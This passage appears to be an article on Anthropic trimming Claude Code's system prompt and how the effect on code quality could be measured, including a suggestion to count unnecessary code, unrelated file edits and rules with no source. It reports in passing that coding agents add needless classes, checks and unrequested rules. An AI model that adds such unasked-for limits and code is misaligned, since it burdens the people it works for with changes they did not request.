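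Shihipar explains that many of the old rules were too strict or contradicted other instructions. One was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for users who wanted them and for some very complex code. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code's comments, naming and style. The 80% figure overstates how much guidance Anthropic removed, because it moved some instructions instead of deleting them. Guidance on code review and verification went into separate files that Claude opens when needed, and instructions for tools went into the tools' descriptions.

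The article doesn't say what the coding evaluations measure. If they only run tests, they would miss most needless code. With GPT-5.3 Codex, for instance, the "anti-slop" prompt made programs much less verbose but didn't change the share of checkpoints solved, so measuring only that share would have shown no loss from removing the prompt.

This doesn't mean the shorter prompt made Claude's code worse. Newer models may need fewer rules, as Shihipar argues, and contradictory rules can cause mistakes. To find out, Anthropic could give Claude the same tasks with each prompt and compare the working patches. It would need to count unnecessary code blocks, changes to unrelated files and rules with no source, as well as failed tests.

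The instruction to match the surrounding code could encourage an agent to write another simple filter in a program with simple filters, but to add more classes and checks in a program where earlier agents have already added them for everything. An evaluation that used only well-kept projects would not detect the second effect.

A shorter system prompt can still benefit from a statement of scope. A capable model can often infer a project's style from its code, so a general rule about style may add little, but the model needs to be told facts that only the owner knows. Shihipar similarly advises keeping CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, short and focused on what isn't obvious from the code. In the shop's file, "write simple code" would probably be less useful than "staff still look up orders from 2021".
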